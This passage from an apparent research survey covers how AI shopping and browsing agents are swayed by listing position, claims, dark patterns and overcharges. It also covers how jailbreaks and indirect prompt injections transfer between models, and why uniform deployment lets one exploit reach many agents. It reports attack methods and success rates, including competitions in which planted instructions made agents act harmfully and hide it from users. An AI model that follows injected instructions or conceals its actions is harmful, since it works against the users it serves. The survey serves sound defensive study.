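| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jev | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

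Jev is a newer kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table leaves out Amazon's Nova Micro, which kept choosing some of the products even at more than double the price. Buecheler and colleagues attribute this to the model being insensitive to price, since it also chose the more expensive of two identical products about half the time when their prices differed by 10%.

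In a simple model of choice, a claim's price-equivalent is its effect on the agent's choices divided by the agent's sensitivity to price. Claude Sonnet, for example, favored products with expert endorsements when prices were equal but would pay almost nothing extra for an endorsement. A price-sensitive agent can therefore have a clear bias and still be a poor target for exploitation.

The strongest popularity claim comes closest to passing all three tests, because it was worth at least 8% to every model in the table and takes only one sentence to make. However, the study treated its claims as true, and popularity is some evidence of quality, so a user might reasonably want the agent to pay a little more for a popular product. The framing effect is more clearly a mistake, since both descriptions gave the same fact, but it is less consistent across models, because the framing had no effect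 on two of the six.

Measuring a model first also helps identify a more effective claim. On five pairs of headphones, Buecheler and colleagues scored nine claims, chose the one with the highest price-equivalent, and tested it again on fresh trials. Its effect was 13 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. The products came from only six pairs in each of two categories, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between claims.

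### Position on the page and rewritten listings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied choices among more than two products. Their mock shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages with random positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at screenshots of these pages and chose one product from each.

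To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model. It gives product j a score Uⱼ, the sum of contributions from its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and other fixed qualities. The probability that the agent chooses it is then

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ), summed over all eight products.

If all eight products are identical, only position matters. The published estimates then imply these shares, in percent, where an unbiased agent would give each position 12.5:

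| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, left to right | 11, 27, 23, 15 | 37, 12, 12, 12 | 13, 8, 20, 17 |
| Bottom row, left to right | 3, 8, 7, 5 | 13, 4, 4, 4 | 9, 6, 14, 12 |

All three models choose products in the top row more often, but the best position in that row varies by model. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second place in the top row multiplies its share by about six with Claude Sonnet 4 but reduces it with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

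The model also gives the price increase that a better position can offset. Price enters the score as a logarithm, so an advantage of β offsets a price increase of exp(β/b) − 1, where b is the strength of the response to price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score and b is 1.623, which gives exp(0.754) − 1, or 113%. A product moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore cost slightly more than twice as much and still sell as often. The same move offsets a price increase of 91% with GPT-4.1 and only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

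Buecheler and colleagues found far smaller values when agents chose between two identical products. For models that responded strongly to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2%. This is probably because a price difference is easy to see between two identical products but hard to weigh among eight different ones. The value of a good position on a real site probably depends a lot on how easily the agent can compare the products.

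Position bias is most useful to a shop's owner, who controls the order of products and can change it for free. A seller usually has to pay for a better position, and the product may then carry a "sponsored" label, which reduced a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. Combining both effects, and ignoring the product it displaces, a paid move from the bottom row to the top would raise that 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether an advertisement is profitable might therefore depend on which model the shopper's agent uses.

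The shop's own recommendation badge had a larger effect, raising a 10% chance to 24%, 20% and 43% respectively. A scarcity label had little effect or slightly reduced the chance, consistent with its low price-equivalent.

Sellers do control their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues chose one product in each category and gave a language model the product's description and the market shares of all eight products. They asked it to make the description more appealing to AI buyers without inventing features. They compared 200 choices made before the change with 200 made after it, using the same arrangements of products. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

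The results behind these averages vary widely. In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and category, the new description made no significant difference, while in the other six it produced gains of between 9 and 24 points. A single rewrite is an unreliable exploit, but it costs so little that a seller could afford many failures. The experiment did not test what happens when rivals also rewrite their descriptions, which might cancel most of the gains.

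### First offers and bargaining

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put agents on both sides of the market. In Microsoft's simulation, up to 100 customers' agents deal with 300 businesses' agents. Each customer wants certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches, asks businesses for details, receives offers and pays for one. If V is the value of having the need met, P is the price, and F is 1 when the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, the customer's benefit is

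U = V × F − P.

The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If the average price is $10, a customer gains $10 by buying the right meal at that price and loses $10 by buying the wrong one.

Agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, and the third almost never. The pattern appeared in every model tested. It depended on which business replied first and did not reflect a general preference for whatever comes first, since the frontier models of the time chose almost equally among the first, second and third businesses in the search results.

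A seller can reply quickly at little expense and without knowing which model the customer uses. It is less clear how much the bias harms the customer. If all the offers are equally good, taking the first one does no harm, and with the three best-matching businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. The experiment does not establish how much more a fast seller could charge before an agent would wait for a better offer.

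Some businesses also used false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. These tactics redirected many of the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and usually little on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In ABxLab, however, GPT-4.1's choices had shifted 57 points in response to statements about fully matched products. The marketplace claims may have had less effect because they were more blatant, or because the customers' specific requirements left fewer ties for a claim to break.

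An agent that resists familiar manipulation may still be vulnerable to strange kinds. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a language model and 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 odd bargaining strategies. They tested the strategies in a simple market where any price between $4 and $8 benefits both sides. In 1,000 rounds without the strategies, GPT-5 always reached a price in that range. When the buyer used them, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

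The 0.5% is an average, so a few strategies may still work often, and an adversary could find and reuse them. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers tricks that work on people, so agents have no learned response to tricks that people would dismiss.

### Deceptive web pages

Web designers have long used *dark patterns*, interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, built WebDecept to add seven deceptive patterns to a mock shop. Five agents attempted 45 shopping tasks under each pattern, once with a general warning about untrustworthy websites and once with detailed safety rules. The table gives the percentage of runs reaching the deception in which the agent did something unsafe, first with the warning and then with the rules:

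| Pattern | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 53 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 41 |
| Pop-up tailored to the task | 83 → 6 | 2 → 0 | 100 → 89 |
| Banner | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Banner tailored to the task | 34 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 7 |
| Altered link | 100 → 84 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Item secretly added to the cart | 100 → 14 | 100 → 11 | 100 → 27 |
| Total price raised by 20% | 100 → 88 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 |

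Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus also failed every time on the last three patterns when they had only the warning. The altered link is an unusually severe test because the software changed the destination of whichever link the agent ought to click next, without changing what appeared on the screen. An agent that worked normally would fall for it unless it checked the page's underlying text.

The test with the changed price is more informative. The safety rules required agents to check that the total matched the items plus shipping and taxes, but GPT-5.1 still paid the extra 20% every time. It caught increases of 50% and 100% more often. The agents seem to assume that the checkout page correctly reflects what they put in the cart. A dishonest shop could exploit this with little effort against all five models, and small overcharges would be the least likely to be caught. But only someone who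 controls the page can do this, and the overcharge leaves a record that a customer or regulator could find.

WebDecept has no human comparison, and two other studies differ on how well people resist dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 artificial tasks and 100 taken from real websites. Dark patterns worked on the agents in 60 to 79% of the artificial tasks and on people in 31%. None of the unwanted outcomes occurred when the researchers removed the patterns. The gap between agents and people was widest for displays of other people's activity or approval, which worked on GPT-5 89% of the time and on people 18%.

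The artificial tasks may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers used one round of feedback from an agent's attempts to make the deceptions harder. On the tasks from real websites, the figures were 55 to 71% for agents and 33% for people. *SusBench* (2025) compared five agents with 29 people and found that both groups avoided dark patterns at similar rates overall, with most of the agents avoiding 62 to 66%. Differences in the mix of patterns probably explain part of the disagreement, so neither study supports a general claim that agents are easier to deceive than people.

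Agents are more likely to be deceived when a page contains several traps. If three traps each have an independent 30% chance of working, at least one will work 66% of the time. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports a further effect, in which agents fell for patterns that they had resisted when each appeared alone.

### What changes in new versions

Some of these weaknesses shrink as models improve. In ACES, GPT-4o failed to choose a product with a slightly higher rating than seven otherwise identical ones 72% of the time, and its successor GPT-4.1 failed about 16% of the time. GPT-5.1 ignored the pop-ups that GPT-4o often clicked. ABxLab tested three generations of OpenAI's main model, and its results are more mixed. The figures are changes in a product's chance of selection, in percentage points:

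| Feature of the product | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed first, original pairs | −10 | +8 | +17 |
| Viewed first, equal ratings and prices | −40 | −14 | −5 |
| Higher rating, original pairs | +34 | +43 | +62 |
| Added statement, original pairs | +31 | +30 | +13 |
| Added statement, equal ratings and prices | +62 | +57 | +53 |

The effect of order almost disappeared on matched pairs, but on the original pairs it was statistically significant only for GPT-5. Statements lost more than half their influence when the products differed, but kept most of it when they did not. The response to ratings nearly doubled, which may be an improvement for most users but would also make fake ratings more valuable.

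Cuvin and colleagues report that dark patterns work better on larger models and on models that reason more, but their comparison of leading models gives this little support. With the same software, GPT-5 fell for dark patterns in 71% of the artificial tasks and GPT-4o in 79%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same rate. The overcharging result is stronger evidence that a weakness can persist, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both missed the 20% increase every time when they had only the general warning.

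Other biases reverse when the model changes. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference in ACES moved from the bottom row to the top, and the market shares of several products changed substantially. In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano was 93 points more likely to choose the first-viewed of two matched products, while GPT-5 Nano was 44 points less likely. A seller who had paid for a favored position could lose sales because of it after an update. Position biases therefore often fail the stability test, though an adversary who can query the new version can measure them again. Telling the agent to ignore position did not remove the bias in ACES, and neither did replacing the screenshot with a plain ranked list.

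As of early December 2026, no published test of this kind appears to cover the leading general-purpose models released that autumn. Huang and colleagues mention unpublished results in which GPT-5.4 was vulnerable in a similar pattern to GPT-5.

The best recent evidence concerns Jev. Like GPT-4o, it always chose products with strong popularity claims when prices were equal, but it paid much less for most of them. When nothing else distinguished two products, it usually chose the one listed first. A model of this type can turn a slight preference into a fixed rule. In *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), for example, agents running on Jev and two similar models always take the most probable option, so an agent with a 51% to 49% preference would make the same choice every time it faced identical options.

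Jev's preferences also depend on how a shop presents its data. When Buecheler and colleagues supplied the same product details in a structured format instead of ordinary text, the effect of a strong popularity claim rose from the equivalent of a 2.0% price difference to that of a 10.8% difference. A seller who measured Jev's behavior in one shop could therefore badly mispredict its behavior in another.

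## Whether a jailbreak that works on one language model works on others

A trick that sways one shopping agent can fail or backfire on another. Researchers can use jailbreaks to test on a larger scale how much rival systems share weaknesses, because they can run the same thousands of inputs on many models. The transfer rates found so far range from almost zero to above 80%.

### Fragile features in image classifiers

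Researchers first studied this kind of transfer in image classifiers, networks that label what a picture shows. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image, and the same change often works on other classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found patterns of faint noise that could each cause errors on most natural images and also worked well against other networks.

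Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation. Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the value of some feature in image x, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an adversary can make:

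useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of [min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, so classifiers learn fragile features as well as robust ones. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, so a change to the input that flips one of these features for one classifier will often flip it for another.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures slightly so that a classifier mistook them for something else, then relabeled them to match the mistake, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still labeled 63% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. The fragile features must therefore contain real information. The researchers also compared five network designs. Those that learned more from such pictures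 were also easier to fool with changes made for the original classifier, as the explanation predicts. The researchers caution that fragile features may not be the only cause of these errors.

Text systems had similar weaknesses before chatbots became common. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short pieces of text that caused errors when added to any input. These triggers also revealed heuristics the systems had learned. For example, question-answering models relied heavily on the words surrounding an answer.

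### Early results for language models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that automatically generated jailbreaks could transfer from small open models to commercial ones. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), jailbreaks made for the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5.

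In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) then applied the same method to 13 open models and found that jailbreaks transferred inconsistently. Jailbreaks made for the models in the 2023 study worked on some of the others but on average had no effect on versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Developers had trained those three with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Jailbreaks did not transfer reliably even between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models, in either direction.

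Many of the jailbreaks made for these better-protected models were weak even against those models. Those made for the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points. A jailbreak that barely works on the model it was made for is unlikely to work on others, so their failure to transfer is poor evidence about whether stronger jailbreaks would.

The result was more clearly negative for image jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that accept images and text. Image jailbreaks always worked on the models they were made for but transferred little or not at all to others, even those with the same vision component or underlying language model.

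The exceptions were jailbreaks that partly transferred between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from the same components and trained on overlapping data. An image made to jailbreak the first model raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% for the first model. In another test, a jailbreak made for a model early in its training lost most of its effect after further training.

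All the models in these studies are several generations old. Both groups had trouble finding transferable jailbreaks, but they say they are not claiming that none exist.

### Similar models share more jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to work out when jailbreaks transfer between models. They studied 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 test inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model, about two million in total. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and how useful it was.

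A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores. The jailbreak counts as *successful* if at least one of those scores is 0.5 or higher. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.8, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.08 but still counts as successful.

The researchers also needed a way to compare models whose internal workings may have different sizes. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. Angell and colleagues recorded the representations of 10,000 harmless prompts about four-fifths of the way through each model's layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest representations and drew a link to each. The result is a nearest-neighbor graph, G. For models A and B,

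similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|,

which is the number of links that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in at least one.

If the two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbors of every prompt, they share 50 of the 150 distinct neighbors each prompt has across both models, so the similarity is one third. If the neighbors were random, the models would agree on about one in 100, and the similarity would be 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbors.

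Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They then averaged the two directions for each two models, which left 190 values.

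No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so high similarity seems sufficient for jailbreaks to transfer but not necessary. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity, and Angell and colleagues suggest that the relationship gets stronger as models grow. But that comparison covers only six models, and four of its 15 pairings are within a single family.

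The AUROC measures how well an adversary could predict which jailbreaks will transfer, not how many do. It would be a perfect 1 even if only 100 of the 10,329 inputs succeeded on the target, as long as those were the 100 strongest on the source.

### Shared representations or gaps in safety training

Similar models often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety training, so the correlation between similarity and jailbreak transfer does not by itself show that similarity causes transfer. But when Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models from different families more similar, jailbreak transfer between them also rose.

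Jailbreaks probably exploit something in how models represent text generally, which rival models may have in common. Angell and colleagues found that similarity between models predicted jailbreak transfer, even though they measured similarity on harmless prompts and raised it using only the target's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks are commonly explained as gaps in safety training, which fails to cover unusual inputs. That explanation doesn't fully account for the result, because it implies that two models should share a jailbreak only when their safety training left the same gaps.

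Safety training still matters, because Meade and colleagues found large differences between models trained in different ways. The experiment also leaves some doubt about the exact cause, because training one model on another's answers may change more than its representations, and the rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in measured similarity.

Other evidence about shared representations is mixed. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) cites work in which a simple mathematical mapping between two models' final representations preserved much of their behavior, but it also cites reports of mappings that failed across different kinds of reasoning. In another study it cites, researchers transferred a direction associated with misalignment from one model's representations to another's. This changed the second model's behavior, but random directions changed it about as much.

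Models may still have enough in common to help defenders. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses stored responses from previously tested models to predict how susceptible an untested model will be to jailbreaks, at a fraction of the usual cost.

### Why images transferred less than text

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute the difference between text and image attacks to where each attack acts. Suppose two networks compute the same function. The first stores an input as (p, q) and outputs p. The second stores it as (q, p) and also outputs p. A change to the input affects both outputs equally, but adding 1 to the first stored number raises only the first network's output.

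In general, let the first network's output be w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of input x and w is a list of weights. If the second network's representation is a rotated version of the first, an attack that adds δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the second effect, as a fraction of the first, is approximately

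√(2 / (πH)).

With 4,096 dimensions, a plausible size for a language model, this is only about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is a true input to vision-language models, while an image acts more like a direct change to the model's representation. Many of these models use an adapter to convert the vision component's output into a form the language model can use, and adapters differ greatly in how they do this. In the researchers' tests, text jailbreaks did transfer between vision-language models. Success rates on new models ranged from 0 to 100%, and there was some sign that jailbreaks transferred better between models built on the same language model.

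In experiments, direct attacks on language models' representations did not transfer between independently developed models. They transferred well between models fine-tuned from the same base, because those models had almost identical representations.

This account fits with Angell and colleagues' findings, although the two groups define similarity differently. Rotating a representation does not change which prompts are closest to each other, so the two networks in the example above would have a nearest-neighbor similarity of 1. An attack on one network's representation can still fail on the other, while a text jailbreak would transfer perfectly. Under Gupta and colleagues' theory, two models can respond alike to text even if they represent it differently, which helps explain why some of Angell and colleagues' dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

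### The same data can produce different weaknesses

If models learn their weaknesses from their data, two models trained on the same data should fail on the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 150 models of one billion parameters each. They took three base models trained separately on each of 25 data collections, then gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers then compared how often each pair of models failed to refuse each prompt:

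| What the two models share | Correlation between prompts' success rates | Second model's success rate on the first's most effective tenth of prompts, relative to the first's |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 99% |
| The same data, separate training runs | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% |

Sharing a base model mattered far more than sharing data, which agrees with Itzhak and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's cognitive biases come mostly from its base model. Even when the researchers repeated one training run with the same data, data order and starting weights, the new models were only slightly more alike than models from unrelated runs on the same data, because of tiny differences in how the hardware performed the calculations.

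These figures weaken a simple version of the shared-data explanation but do not refute it. The correlation was still 0.779 for models with different data, so most of the pattern was common to all of them. The 25 collections may share much of their content, and every model had the same architecture. Some of the agreement also arose simply because every model tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks.

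Separate training matters more to an adversary who relies on one jailbreak method. In 67% of pairs of models built from the same base, the most effective of 91 methods on one model was also the most effective on the other. For pairs from separate training runs on the same data, the figure was 27%. Where the best methods differed, the first model's best method may still work on the second, but less well than another.

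### Results from public competitions

Competitions better show what determined people can do against leading models. In one held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Some participants talked to the agent directly, while others used *indirect prompt injection*, planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

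The organizers later tested the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on well-protected models usually worked on less protected ones too, and models from the same developer had similar vulnerabilities. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, two models that had not been in the competition.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide this from its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model:

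| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Jailbreaks therefore transfer mostly from well-protected models to weaker ones. This matches Angell and colleagues' finding that an attack's strength affects whether it transfers, since only a strong attack can beat a well-protected model. However, the top row is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model before trying it on another, much as a human player adapted the cyclic exploit to other Go programs. This makes the measured transfer higher than it would be for attacks developed against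 a single model.

A test on newer models found much less transfer. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, took attacks that people had written for a public contest against a simulated bank's payment agent and replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In the main comparison, an attack succeeded only if the agent paid someone whom the bank's policy did not allow. When the models received each attacker's full conversation, 73 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model:

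| Models beaten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 33 | 28 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

No attack succeeded on more than five of the 14 models. An attack that succeeded on one model also succeeded, on average, on about 9% of the other 13.

This is some evidence that transfer between current models can be weak, but the set of successes is small and unusual. Eight contest sessions produced 111 of the 130 successes in the table, all using the same basic idea. Uchibeke's company sells the kind of payment check that the study evaluates, though the low transfer rate does not obviously favor its product.

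### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different models and attacks. Meade and colleagues included several well-protected models that the 2023 study had left out, and attacks transferred especially poorly to these. Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, whereas most of the attacks Uchibeke replayed succeeded against none. Language can also matter. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that, of the models it tested, Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable in English and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Mexican Spanish.

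The choice of judge can change the answer just as much. The 2023 study looked for particular phrases in a model's response, while Meade and colleagues used a language model trained to recognize harmful content. Angell and colleagues warn that weaker judges tend to exaggerate transfer because they count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Chang and colleagues' study measured an average success rate of 53% with an automatic judge, which fell to 28% after a check of the judge's labels.

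Uchibeke avoided the problem by checking where the money went. Two AI judges read the same conversations, and one missed 36% of the forbidden payments while the other missed less than 1%. Even with a perfect record of the payments, measured transfer depends on how a study defines success. Under one of the bank's policies, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to request a payment, but all of these payments went to a recipient the policy allowed. A study that counted every request as a successful attack would have wrongly reported very strong transfer.

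Finally, studies differ in how many chances they give an attack. A jailbreak that works on 10% of responses will usually fail in a single trial but has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent trials. Meade and colleagues took one response to each prompt, and Angell and colleagues used the best of ten. In the 2025 competition's follow-up tests, one attack per rule made agents break 20% to 60% of the rules tested, and ten attacks per rule brought this close to 100% for most models.

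Some attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' tests failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model where the attacks had first worked. One failed trial on a second model is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak doesn't transfer, especially if an adversary can easily try again.

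## Whether uniform deployment lets one exploit reach many agents

Practically all jailbreaks that work on one copy of a model work on its other copies, but only some also work on rival models. How much harm this can do depends partly on how the failures of many agents add up.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average ten will fail, whether the agents are identical or independent. If they are independent, the number will almost always be between 1 and 20. If they are identical and all receive the same input, all 1,000 will fail on one day in 100 and none will fail on the other 99. A bank that can easily refund ten customers a day may be unable to refund a thousand at once.

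Most groups of agents fall between these extremes. Let N be the number of agents, p each agent's chance of failing, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation of the number of failures, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

In the example above, this is about 3 when ρ is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1 and 99 when ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation makes large joint failures much more likely.

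These figures assume that the agents receive inputs at random. If 1% of inputs cause a failure, an adversary who tries random inputs on a private copy of the agent will find one that causes a failure after about 100 attempts, and can then send it to all 1,000 agents.

An exploit also costs about the same to find however many people use the system. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find and earns $10 per victim. If 20,000 people all use one system, the adversary profits by $150,000. If they divide equally among ten systems with unrelated weaknesses, each exploit reaches 2,000 people and earns $20,000, so none is worth finding. But with 200,000 people, all ten systems are worth attacking, and using ten systems instead of one only reduces the adversary's profit from $1.95 million to $1.5 million. Variety therefore prevents harm only when each system has too few users to cover the cost of finding an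 exploit.

An exploit that rarely works can still be worthwhile to an attacker if it reaches enough agents. According to PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell*, Anthropic considers a 1% success rate against web-browsing agents a significant risk for large businesses.

### How many exploits it takes to break a varied group

The example with ten systems assumed that their weaknesses were unrelated, but real systems overlap. Transfer rates don't reveal how many exploits an adversary would need to reach most of a varied group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that does. For a pool of M models, *systemic adversarial robustness* is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together compromise a chosen share of the pool, divided by M:

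SAR = (1/M) × min { |V| : the inputs in V together compromise at least (1 − δ) × M models }.

Here V is a set of inputs, |V| is its size, and δ is the share of the pool that the adversary is willing to leave unbroken. SAR is 1/M if one input breaks every model, and 1 if every model needs its own input and δ is 0. The definition also sets SAR to 1 if no set of inputs reaches the target.

For example, take six models, A to F, and three possible inputs:

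| Input | Models it compromises |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

Inputs 2 and 3 together break all six models, so SAR is 2/6, or 0.33. Input 1 alone is enough to break two thirds of the pool, so SAR for that target is 1/6, or 0.17.

Finding the smallest set is a set-cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for large pools. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a *greedy* method, which repeatedly picks the input that breaks the most remaining models. In the example, it picks input 1 first and then still needs both of the others, giving 3/6 instead of 2/6. For six models, the method would need at most 2.8 times the true minimum if each step found the best available input. In practice, the search can also miss inputs, which this bound doesn't cover. Both errors make a pool look safer than it is.

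The researchers used this method to study *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They started with a pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and a more varied pool of eight from five developers. They trained every model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage they estimated how many inputs it took, averaged over 100 harmful requests, to get harmful answers from all of the models or from half of them:

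| Stage | Six models: all | Six models: half | Eight models: all | Eight models: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 | 1.22 | 5.408 | 2.04 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 1.21 | 4.072 | 1.49 |
| After Claude Opus 4.6 as well | 1.728 | 1.01 | 3.824 | 1.40 |

The number of attacks needed for the whole pool fell by 47% for the six models and 29% for the eight. Part of the drop may be due to the models becoming weaker individually, since a model that complies with the plain request needs no attack. A third pool, of ten small models, allows a rough comparison. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced the pool's systemic robustness by 15.0% and the models' average individual robustness by 5.3%. In a simpler experiment with 20 networks that recognize handwritten digits, a shared teacher made the pool easier to break without noticeably weakening the individual networks, so testing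 one model at a time would miss the effect.

The absolute numbers probably don't apply to commercial assistants, because the six models started as base models without safety training and the method assumes an attacker with full access to every model. Still, the training resembles what developers do. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, and versions of five developers' open models have been trained on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. The result also fits Angell and colleagues' finding that training one model on another's answers made jailbreaks transfer better between them.

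### Errors that models from different companies share

Models can also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one from Helm with 71 models and one from HuggingFace with 349. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

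More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Accuracy mattered more than a shared developer on Helm, but less on HuggingFace. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed roughly 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer added 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, sharing a developer added almost 7, and sharing an architecture added almost 8.

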